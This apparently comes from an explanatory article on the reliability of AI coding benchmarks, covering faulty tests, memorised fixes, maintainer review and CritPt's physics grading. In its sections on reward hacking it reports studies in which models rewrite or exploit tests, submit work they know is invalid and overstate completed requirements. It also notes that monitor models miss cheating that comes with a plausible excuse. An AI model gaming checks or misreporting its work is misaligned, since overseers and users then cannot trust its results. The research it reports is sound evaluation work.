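In this example, 65.5 of every 100 patches are correct according to the judge. The tests reject 24 of these, or 37%, and accept 8.5 of the 34.5 wrong ones, or 25%, so the reported score is 50%. Whatever the pass rate, the judge's score is 15.5 points higher than the tests', because that is the difference between 24 and 8.5.

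There are good reasons to doubt that the tests were this bad. Datacurve published the audit to launch DeepSWE, its rival benchmark, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The audit also covered only 30 tasks. Each accounts for 3.3% of the trials, so about seven whose tests rejected every correct answer could have produced the whole 24%.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. If about a quarter of the tasks can fail a correct program, the models would have to solve almost all of those tasks and have almost every solution rejected for 24% of all trials to be false fails. Faults in the harness may explain part of the difference, and the judge's own mistakes may explain the rest.

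Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* examines a smaller set of such disagreements, 152 patches that failed the benchmark's tests but that a model judge had rated above the average passing patch. Another model sorted them by cause. It classed 23% as valid solutions with a different design from the original, and 47% as near misses that had the right idea but an incidental fault such as a broken import. In about a fifth, the judge had missed plain defects. Faros AI sells a service that grades code without running it, so it had no obvious reason to understate its judge's success. Its judge scored patches on a scale, whereas Datacurve's gave a yes or no, so the percentages can't be applied to Datacurve's results. They do suggest that a patch is often wrong when a model judge rates it well but it fails the tests.

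### What the errors do to a score

Let q be the share of a model's answers that are really correct, a the share of wrong answers that pass, and b the share of correct answers that fail. The reported score is:

**score = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a**

Suppose the tests pass 10% of wrong programs (a) and fail 20% of correct ones (b). A model that is right 20% of the time scores 24%, because some of its many wrong programs pass. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 52%, one that is right 90% of the time scores 73%, and a perfect model would score 80%. The errors cancel when the share of programs that are correct, q, is a/(a + b), which is one third here. The score is too high when q is below that value and too low when q is above it.

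The errors also multiply every gap between models by 1 − a − b, or 0.7 in this example, so a real lead of 30 points appears as 21. False fails matter more as models improve, because a better model submits fewer wrong answers that the tests could accept by mistake. This may be why most of the large audits date from 2026, when the leading models had solved most of the sound tasks and faulty tasks made up much of the unsolved remainder.

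The formula assumes that a and b are the same for every model, but an agent that happens to choose the same names as the original developers does better. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, studied this on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded tasks. In 25 of them, at least one test depends on a name or file path that the description doesn't state and an agent can't infer. Parts of a project with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts without one. When Ding removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, the tests stopped compiling in 126 of 128 cases.

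The affected tests hardly changed how agents ranked on SWE-Milestone. But on Verified, 28 of the top 30 agents would change rank if every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests counted as solved. The top 30 have similar scores, so even a small correction can reorder them.

Running each task more often doesn't remove this kind of error, because an unfair test rejects the same correct solution every time.

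### Writing fairer tests

The most direct remedy is to test only behaviour a user of the program could observe. For pylint-4551, a test could run pyreverse on a small file with type hints and check the resulting diagram. A solution could then use any function name.

DeepSWE takes this approach. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks from 91 active projects in five languages, each with a hand-written grader that checks observable behaviour. Datacurve's judge disagreed with these graders far less often, finding false passes in 0.3% of trials and false fails in 1.1%. This is encouraging, though Datacurve was assessing its own benchmark.

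Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, checked the tests without a judge by running them on each task's reference solution. At first all 113 solutions failed because Kim's machine lacked a Docker component. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when Kim reran them individually. Kim couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad task, a flaky test or a change in the environment. For at least those four tasks, a fail is very weak evidence about the model.

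Tests written specifically for a benchmark can also fail correct programs. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a test suite built for its own benchmark, 24 of which caused correct work to fail. Still, writing or choosing tasks with the tests in mind seems to help. Ding examined four other benchmarks. At least a third of the tasks had hidden requirements in those that used release notes or language-model summaries as descriptions, compared with almost none in those where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

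One way to repair an existing task is to change its test. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes three patches from Claude Opus 5.5 that added the requested feature but failed because they didn't copy an incidental choice in the reference solution. The same patches passed after the test was changed. The risk is that a looser test also accepts wrong answers, as Aggarwal and Hu's experiment shows.

Dan and colleagues mostly changed the instructions rather than the hidden tests. Engineers added the missing requirement, and a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then wrote a program from the new text. The repair was accepted only if that program passed the hidden tests. When the missing detail would have given away the solution, the team dropped the task. The engineers' review took 23 people 404 hours. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so very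 few can still be rejecting correct answers outright.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) sets a stricter standard of proof in its audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Models can flag a test as possibly unfair, but the audit counts it as unfair only after someone has written an alternative fix and the tests have rejected it. Anyone who disagrees can then inspect that fix. Only 184 of 588 repair attempts met the audit's conditions.

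Users need to know about these faults to judge a benchmark's score properly. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With each score, the publisher would report how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what it did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also report a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants companies to do the same for their private benchmarks, whose results outsiders cannot check.

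OpenAI's audits don't meet this standard because OpenAI published its conclusions without each task's label. Researchers therefore can't recalculate old SWE-bench Pro scores to exclude the tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Ding has published corrected lists of tests, and Aggarwal and Hu have released their data, so researchers can already calculate a second score for some benchmarks.

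## Can a model pass without solving the task?

A model can pass even a fair and thorough test suite without working out the solution, because the task and its fix may have been in its training data. It can also write code that satisfies the tests instead of the task description. Hiding the tests helps a great deal with the second problem, but it doesn't stop a model from reproducing a memorized fix.

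### Remembered solutions

SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 named the parameter in its written reasoning and gave about the right Django version for it.

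OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given each task's description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to get the other models to produce details it hadn't supplied. A judge model rated each reply, another checked that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed too much, and people reviewed the strongest examples.

All three models reproduced something from memory. GPT-5.2 was given a task's number and a fragment of its description, about not querying a database when the username is missing. It reproduced the developers' fix, including the condition for a missing password, which the fragment didn't mention. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's number and recited details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment that the developers had deleted. That is weaker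 evidence that it had seen the fix, because it could have learned the comment from the old code alone.

OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so how much this affected scores is unclear. Fifteen turns of leading questions may also extract details a model wouldn't recall in an ordinary attempt. The 31 unexpected passes are more direct evidence. If memory explained all of them, it added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score.

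Remembering the fix helps a model most on tasks with unfair tests. A strong model can often solve a sound task without having seen the fix, so memory adds little there. But when the tests require a name that the task doesn't state, a model needs more than programming ability, and remembering the fix gives it the name. Once the leading models can solve most of the sound tasks, the remaining differences between their scores depend more on which models have seen the fixes.

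### Tasks a model can't have seen

Writing new tasks, as Chen and colleagues did for HumanEval, helps only until copies spread online. OpenAI recommends protecting published benchmarks with passwords and removing training data that contains canary strings, unique pieces of text that mark a file as part of a benchmark. Filtering doesn't work if a developer skips it or if somebody reposts the tasks without the string.

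Private tasks are safer but expensive, and outsiders can't check them for faults. For GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers.

Another option is to record when each task appeared. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 612 problems from three programming-contest sites, with the date of each contest. It scores a new model only on problems published after the model's training data ends, or after the model's release if the developer doesn't say when the training data ends.

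The problems' publication dates also reveal contamination. A coding model that DeepSeek released in September 2023 did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 than on earlier ones. GPT-4o, Codestral and Claude 3 Sonnet showed similar drops, but at different dates. If the drops were due to harder contests, all the models' scores should have fallen at the same time.

Each two-month period has only about 40 LeetCode problems, so a score of 50% for one period has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Jain and colleagues therefore average over several months and sites when they compare models.

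Dated tasks also become less useful over time. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the latest public release of LiveCodeBench in July 2026 still ended with problems from April 2025. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, uses that release and tests only on its more recent problems. Choosing recent problems can't rule out prior exposure for a model whose training data runs past April 2025. The problems have also become too easy. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* page lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.52%, and the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

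Test writers can also keep the form of a question and change its details. *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs* (Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson) introduced Turbulence, a benchmark of 60 question templates with blanks. One template asks for a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list, and the benchmark fills in the positions. The tests and the reference solution change to match, so a harness can grade 100 variants of each question automatically. A program memorised for positions 1 to 8 fails when the positions are 3 to 20.

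Twenty-two models answered the 6,000 questions five times at each of two temperatures, producing 1.32 million answers. The best model solved all 100 variants on all five attempts for only 27 of the 60 templates. GPT-4o at temperature 0 did so for 26. For another 21, it solved some variants but failed at least one of the others all five times. Llama 3.1 405B was right all five times when it had to count the parts of a grid that contain exactly 107 numbers, but wrong all five times when 107 was changed to 111.

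A single fixed version of a question can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. The results don't prove that the models were reproducing memorised programs, because the variants aren't equally hard. Many failures involved odd ranges, such as positions 0 to 1. A program that lists every subset of a set may work for small subsets but run out of time or memory on subsets of size 90. Changing the numbers also doesn't reveal whether a model has memorised the general method.

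Good templates also take work to write. After two experienced programmers tried one question from each template, Honarvar and colleagues reworded 10 templates and corrected 10 sets of tests. The tasks are fairly simple and the models are now old, so the method matters more than the scores.

### Why test results make a risky reward

Developers also use test results to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a scoring program gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-reward ones more likely. *GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for code, in which an answer receives 1 if it passes all its tests and −0.3 if it fails any.

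The reward depends only on the verdict, so training reinforces a wrong program that passes as strongly as a right one. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns −0.3. If an honest attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of passing, it earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.3), or −0.17 on average. Code aimed at the tests, with a 90% chance of passing, earns 0.87. Training then unintentionally pushes the model towards aiming at the tests. The pressure is greatest on tasks that the model can't pass honestly, including those with faulty tests that reject correct work. Researchers call earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading "reward hacking".

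Weak test suites make it easier for a model to pass without solving the task. The training problems in APPS have about five tests each on average, which Wang and colleagues raised to 184 by using a model to generate more inputs. The added tests leave fewer gaps to exploit, but a program can still earn the reward by passing them without doing what the user wanted.

### How often models aim at the tests

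An ordinary benchmark records a pass whether a model solved the task or exploited the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) therefore changes the tests to contradict the task descriptions, so that no program can both follow the description and pass. It uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench.

Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected value, so a test might require 5 where the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added one that contradicts it, so the function would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. They told models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and they count any pass as cheating.

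GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. The lower figure seems the safer measure of cheating. A model could misread a description in a way that fits a single altered value, but no sensible reading requires two different answers to the same question. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, which are much shorter. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

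A stricter prompt cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1% on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, which are short, but only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench. Letting the model end the task and flag it for a person worked better on SWE-bench, bringing GPT-5's rate down to 9%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

These figures apply to impossible tasks with tests that the model could read and change, so they don't mean that GPT-5 cheated on half of its ordinary work. But real benchmarks also contain impossible tasks by accident. Zhong and colleagues also gave models the original tasks with visible tests, and most of the suspicious passes they inspected were cheating too.

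*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that raise the score without valid work. It classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, and a prompt stressing valid results lowered that share by only 6.2 points. Agents often submitted work they had recognised as invalid. Because the shortcuts were planted, the rate in everyday work could be much lower. Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 94% of agents running a GPT-5.6 model cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

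*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to the core of an operating system. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The task descriptions call for such combinations, and a reference solution for each task passes both sets of tests.

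Most agents came close to a full score on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. Large gaps were more common on larger programs, and giving agents more steps didn't reliably shrink them.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. An agent that builds each feature in good faith but makes mistakes in how the features interact will show the same gap. Zhao and colleagues did find some deliberate cheating, but weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary bugs. On ImpossibleBench, stronger models tended to cheat more. The gap is still a useful measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality.

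### What evaluators do about it

Hiding the tests is the most effective defence against code written only to pass them. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating on their SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero, but models also solved fewer of the original tasks, probably because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their scores on the original tasks but stopped only some of the cheating.

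A benchmark can avoid this trade-off by giving the agent one set of tests to work with and scoring it on another, as SpecBench does. But if the hidden tests determine the reward during training, the model can still learn to target whatever they check. The developer therefore needs a third set for evaluation that is kept out of training.

Evaluators also keep the final tests and the published fix away from the agent. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes the later part of each project's history, which contains the developers' solution. It grades with the project's own tests and tells the model not to modify them.

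Reviewing successful runs can catch some of the remaining cheating. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read records of runs that had passed impossible tasks. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. In some of the cases they missed, the agent had given a plausible excuse, such as keeping the code compatible with older versions. On long tasks, a model judge's finding no cheating is therefore weak evidence that there was none, and a person should read at least a sample of the successful runs.

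## Does passing the tests mean the code is fit to use?

Often it doesn't. When maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, they would have accepted only about four in ten. A program can pass fair tests honestly and still be slow, insecure or hard to maintain. Both of these functions say whether a list of numbers contains a repeat:

```python
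def has_repeat(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        for j in range(i):
            if xs[i] == xs[j]:
                return True
    return False

def has_repeat(xs):
    return len(set(xs)) < len(xs)
```

The two programs give the same answers almost instantly on short lists, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. On a million different numbers, the first makes about 500 billion comparisons and runs for hours, while the second finishes in a fraction of a second. The difference doesn't matter for a script that checks twenty numbers.

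Besides correct output, users may need code that is readable, secure and fast enough, follows the project's conventions, and doesn't break anything else. SWE-bench's tests partly check whether the code breaks anything else, but they check very little of the other requirements.

### What maintainers would merge

A maintainer looks after an open-source project and decides which proposed changes to merge into it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 model-written changes for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

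The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they normally would. METR didn't tell them who had written each change, and it mixed in 47 of the original human patches for comparison. For each change, they decided whether to accept it or ask for revisions, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to something they would merge. Nobody had told the agents to write tests, so METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which slightly favoured the models.

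The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treats this as the highest score a model could reasonably get, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

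Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs, so they were false passes. Others damaged unrelated code, and some worked but were too long-winded or ignored the project's standards. Better tests could therefore have closed only part of the gap. The mix of faults varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, but more of its passing patches had faults in their basic function. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models.

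METR also estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was scored by running the tests and about 8 minutes when maintainers judged it. These times are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but the difference is large.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to be shrinking.

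The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each agent submitted one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old, so subtracting 24 points from a current model's score wouldn't give a reliable estimate of its real ability.

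### How good a standard is a maintainer?

All 47 human patches had originally been good enough for their projects, yet the reviewers asked for changes to about a third, so a maintainer's approval is far from a fixed standard. Most of these disagreements seem to have been about finishing touches. On average, the reviewers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches at 80% or more.

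Some of the rejections may have been justified, since a project's standards can rise over the years and a reviewer may spot a flaw that a colleague missed. The human patches all pass SWE-bench's tests, but only because Jimenez and colleagues chose tasks and tests for which this was true. So comparing that 100% pass rate with the 68% that maintainers accepted doesn't show that tests are more reliable than maintainers' reviews.

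The 68% is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, and METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The reviewers might also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of the projects. That would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse.

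The result was similar under a more lenient standard. METR also counted a patch as successful if its reviewer judged it more than 80% of the way to a mergeable change, and adjusted for the human patches in the same way. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests. SWE-bench therefore seems to have overstated how much of these models' work was ready to merge, but these results don't establish by exactly how much.

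### Writing the maintainer's judgement down

If maintainers decide differently from one day to the next, a benchmark can ask them to settle their criteria before any answers come in. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, did this for FrontierCode, which it launched in June 2026. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe it, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The grading combines six methods:

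| What the grader examines | What it does | When the change passes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs hidden tests | All the tests pass |
| Behaviour in complex tasks | Has a model adapt the tests or the code so that they fit together, then runs the tests | The adapted tests pass |
| Build, style rules and damage elsewhere | Runs a command, such as the project's own checks | The exit code is zero |
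| Tests the agent wrote | Runs them on the project as it was before the change | The tests fail |
| Scope | Checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with a model's help | The change stays within set limits |
| Code quality | Has a model read the change against written instructions | The model's score reaches a threshold |

Running the agent's tests on the old code is a quick and useful check, because a test that already passes there can't be detecting the fault the agent was supposed to fix. Adapting tests to the answer is meant to prevent false fails like those in pylint-4551, where the tests required a function name that the task never gave. But a model that is allowed to edit the tests or the code could also remove a real failure by mistake.

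Maintainers mark each criterion as either a blocker, meaning they would not merge a change that fails it, or less serious. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

One of the tasks, for a C++ project, asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` that every warning message should use. For messages several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the output can detect the difference. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, meaning it had to be fixed before the change could be merged. Another maintainer might have merged the change and fixed it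 afterwards, so the criteria make the grading consistent, but it still depends on a maintainer's judgment.

The task authors tested their criteria by submitting deliberately bad solutions that might pass, and valid solutions that differed from their own. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but in one place they apply this figure to false passes alone and in another to false passes and false fails together. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check the figure.

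Claude Opus 4.8 led the first results with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. The share of changes that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as these scores, and probably somewhat higher, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose marks on lesser criteria.

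Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, a thorough agent fixes both. Ordinary tests can check this once somebody has thought of it, so these criteria partly make up for tests that check too little. The human fixes often needed improvement too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. METR's maintainers similarly asked for revisions to a third of the human patches.

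Cognition has an interest in the results because it develops its own models. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), it promoted its SWE-2 model with a score of 50.0% on version 1.1 of the benchmark. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and fell from third place to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared on both versions. That is at least some reason to think the company didn't design the new version to favor its own model.

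### Testing for security and speed

FrontierCode still needs a model to judge code quality, but ordinary tests can cover some of the other requirements if somebody writes them. Security is one. Suppose a function stores a user's language preference in an HTTP header, one of the lines of information that browsers and web servers send each other:

```python
def set_language(headers, value):
    headers["Accept-Language"] = value
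    return headers
```

An ordinary test checks that a valid value ends up in the header. A security test tries an attack, here a value with a line break and an extra header hidden after it:

```python
ok = "en-US, en; q=0.9"
assert set_language({}, ok) == {"Accept-Language": ok}

attack = "en\r\nSet-Cookie: admin=1"
assert set_language({}, attack) == {}
```

The function passes the first test but fails the second because it stores whatever it receives. If another program later sends the headers without checking them, an attacker can add their own line to them.

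*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a JavaScript task of this kind from CWEval, a benchmark that tests both function and security. All five answers from a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, worked but let the attack through. Across four open models, 29.2% of the answers that passed the functional tests failed the security tests.

Security tests alone are also inadequate, because a function could pass them by rejecting every input. When the researchers gave Qwen descriptions of relevant weaknesses, its code blocked line breaks but also began to reject legitimate lists of languages. Four of its five answers then passed the security test and failed the functional one. A benchmark should therefore count an answer only if it passes both kinds of test. Current models can do well on this stricter measure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed both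 on 92.1% of attempts with the researchers' own system, which supplies descriptions of weaknesses and lets the model repair its code after running tests.

Passing a security test shows that a particular attack failed. Al Mamun and Uddin took 944 types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue, but a real attacker can try something that no test covers. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can help by searching the whole program for dangerous patterns. It doesn't need an example of the attack, but it tends to raise false alarms that somebody has to sort through.

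Speed is easier to measure. In one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, the agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The harness first checks that the new code gives the same results as the original on many kinds of input. It then times both, and the new code must be at least 5,000 times faster on average. Using a ratio is sensible because a slow machine slows both programs. But the speed test uses only random networks of 300 nodes, all with the same number of connections per node. Because this is in the task description, an agent could tune its program for those networks and leave it slow on others.

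A benchmark can check for damage elsewhere in a project by running all of the project's existing tests, as Wang and colleagues did when they rechecked accepted SWE-bench patches. This requires little beyond computing time, so leaving it out is hard to justify. It can't detect damage to behaviour that the project never tested.

### Code that other people have to change

Maintainability is harder to test because it concerns changes that nobody has made yet. One approach is to make those changes. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates how well agents maintain a project over time. It uses continuous integration, the practice of automatically building and testing software after each change. If early shortcuts make the code hard to extend, later tests should begin to fail. This approach takes many more runs than testing a single fix, and a late failure doesn't show which earlier decision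 caused it.

A benchmark can also measure the code itself. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) gives agents long tasks with repeated changes. It tests the program's behaviour from outside and separately measures how verbose the code has become and how far its structure has eroded. Quality problems accumulated as the agents worked. Such measures are repeatable, since a program can count long functions or duplicated lines, but they are only indirect evidence of readability. An agent could split a long function into ten short ones with meaningless names and score better, even though the code would be harder to follow.

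Evaluators therefore still rely on a person or a model judge to assess names, design and fit with the rest of a project, and model judges have biases. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) requires an answer to pass every hidden test and a separate check of engineering quality, so a judge who likes the code's style can't excuse a failed test.

### Delivering the whole job

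These benchmarks give the agent a description of what to build, even if it is short. In a company, finding out what to build is often part of the job. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) reports on 101 assignments, each using a different real project, in which an agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), the agent starts with a note averaging just over 200 words, and the requirements are typically spread across six colleagues. The agent has to ask for the requirements, look through documents and old chats, resolve contradictions, write the code and hand it over. Hidden tests then check the result.

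The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. KIberblick reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of 101 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7. A user who needed the whole change would have had to finish or repair the work more than nine times out of ten.

Poor communication explains only part of this. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents didn't follow up when someone put off answering. When GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, its test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but it completed no more assignments and still usually left something unfinished or wrong.

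The agents' own reports were unreliable too. Xuan found that 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests. Some of these may be false fails, but an employer who trusted the reports would probably have released a lot of unfinished work.

*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark that compares agents with senior engineers, includes such reports in the grade. More than half of the criteria for passing concern something other than whether the code works. An agent can fail because it didn't warn about a risk or because it overstated what it had done. Even the strongest agents pass only about half their attempts. A harness can check the claim that a requirement is complete by running the relevant tests, but deciding whether the agent should have mentioned a risk usually takes a reader who understands the project.

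## Can questions outside programming be answered in code?

Questions outside programming can be answered in code if the answer is something a program can compute, such as a number, a formula or a rule that turns inputs into outputs. Researchers have built benchmarks of this kind in physics, mathematics and several other sciences. Writing a question with exactly one right answer, and working out that answer correctly, is harder than running the models' answers. Mistakes in both steps have made leading models look much worse at physics than they are.

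### One pendulum, two kinds of answer

A model can use code to work out an answer, or it can submit code as the answer. Suppose the question is how long a one-metre pendulum on Earth takes to swing out and back, if the swings are small. In program-aided prompting, which dates from 2022, the model writes a short program and lets Python do the calculation:

```python
import math
print(2 * math.pi * math.sqrt(1.0 / 9.81))
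```

The program prints about 2.006, and the harness compares this with a stored value, perhaps allowing an error of 1%. Leaving the arithmetic to Python helped early language models a lot, because they often chose the right method and then miscalculated. But the harness grades only the number, so the same number worked out in prose would get the same grade.

The question can also ask for a function that gives the period for any length and any strength of gravity:

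```python
def period(length, g):
    return 2 * math.pi * math.sqrt(length / g)
```

The harness can now try several pendulums, the last of them two metres long and on the Moon:

```python
for length, g, expected in [(1.0, 9.81, 2.0061),
                            (0.25, 9.81, 1.0030),
                            (2.0, 1.62, 6.9813)]:
    assert math.isclose(period(length, g), expected, rel_tol=0.001)
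```

The single number is much easier to get right without knowing the physics. Anyone who remembers that a metre-long pendulum takes about a second each way can answer "2", which is within 1%. A model that uses the length instead of its square root also gets 2.006, because 1 is its own square root. A function with the same mistake gives 0.50 seconds for the quarter-metre pendulum instead of 1.00. A function that always uses Earth's gravity passes the first two tests but gives 2.84 seconds on the Moon instead of 6.98.

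A model can still pass by recalling the formula, which is in introductory textbooks. The question gets harder if the function must also accept the starting angle, because the textbook formula is an approximation for small swings. The true period is 0.2% longer than the formula gives for a pendulum released at 10 degrees, and 18% longer for one released at 90 degrees. With a tolerance of 1%, the textbook formula would pass a suite that tried only small angles but fail a test at 90 degrees. Whoever chooses the inputs has to know where the approximation becomes inaccurate.

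### How CritPt grades research physics

CritPt applies these ideas to unpublished problems from physics research. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 50 physicists wrote 71 challenges on subjects from black holes to the growth of cells. Each challenge is roughly as hard as a warm-up project for a new graduate student and took more than 40 hours of expert work. The physicists also split the challenges into 190 smaller questions, called checkpoints, to show which parts of a problem a model can manage.

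The model first solves the problem in ordinary text and mathematics, then copies its final answer into a Python template, with instructions not to reason further. This lets the model solve the problem however it works best and still produce code the harness can run.

The one challenge with a published solution is about detecting errors in a quantum computer. In one of its checkpoints, a circuit prepares a state of four qubits (the quantum version of bits), and each operation on a pair of qubits goes wrong with probability p. The model has to find the fidelity, a measure of how close the result is to the intended state. An answer in the style of the template might look like this:

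```python
def answer(p):
    F_physical = (1 - 12*p/15)**2
    return F_physical
```

Here `p` is a symbol, so the function returns a formula. Another model might write the same formula as 1 − 8p/5 + 16p²/25. Comparing the two as text would reject this version, but SymPy, the Python algebra library, can verify that they are equal.

CritPt accepts three kinds of answer:

- For a number, the harness allows the margin of error that the physicist chose for that problem. If an exact result exists, the answer must agree with it to 12 significant digits.
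- For a formula, SymPy tries to show that the answer equals the expert's. Where its standard methods are not enough, Zhu and colleagues wrote extra routines for the particular formula.
- For a Python function, the harness runs test cases that physicists chose to cover realistic values and extreme ones.

If an answer has several parts, all of them must be right. The code runs in a sandbox, normally with a 30-second time limit.

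Asking for a function is partly a fallback for formulas that are hard to compare. No program can decide in every case whether two formulas are equal, and some physics results have many equivalent forms. Running two functions on the same inputs avoids the algebra, but it can miss a difference if the functions agree on the inputs chosen.

Zhu and colleagues also require each question to state its symbols, conventions and units, so that a model does not fail for, say, giving an energy in a different unit. The question should be solvable from public knowledge, but a web search should not turn up the answer.

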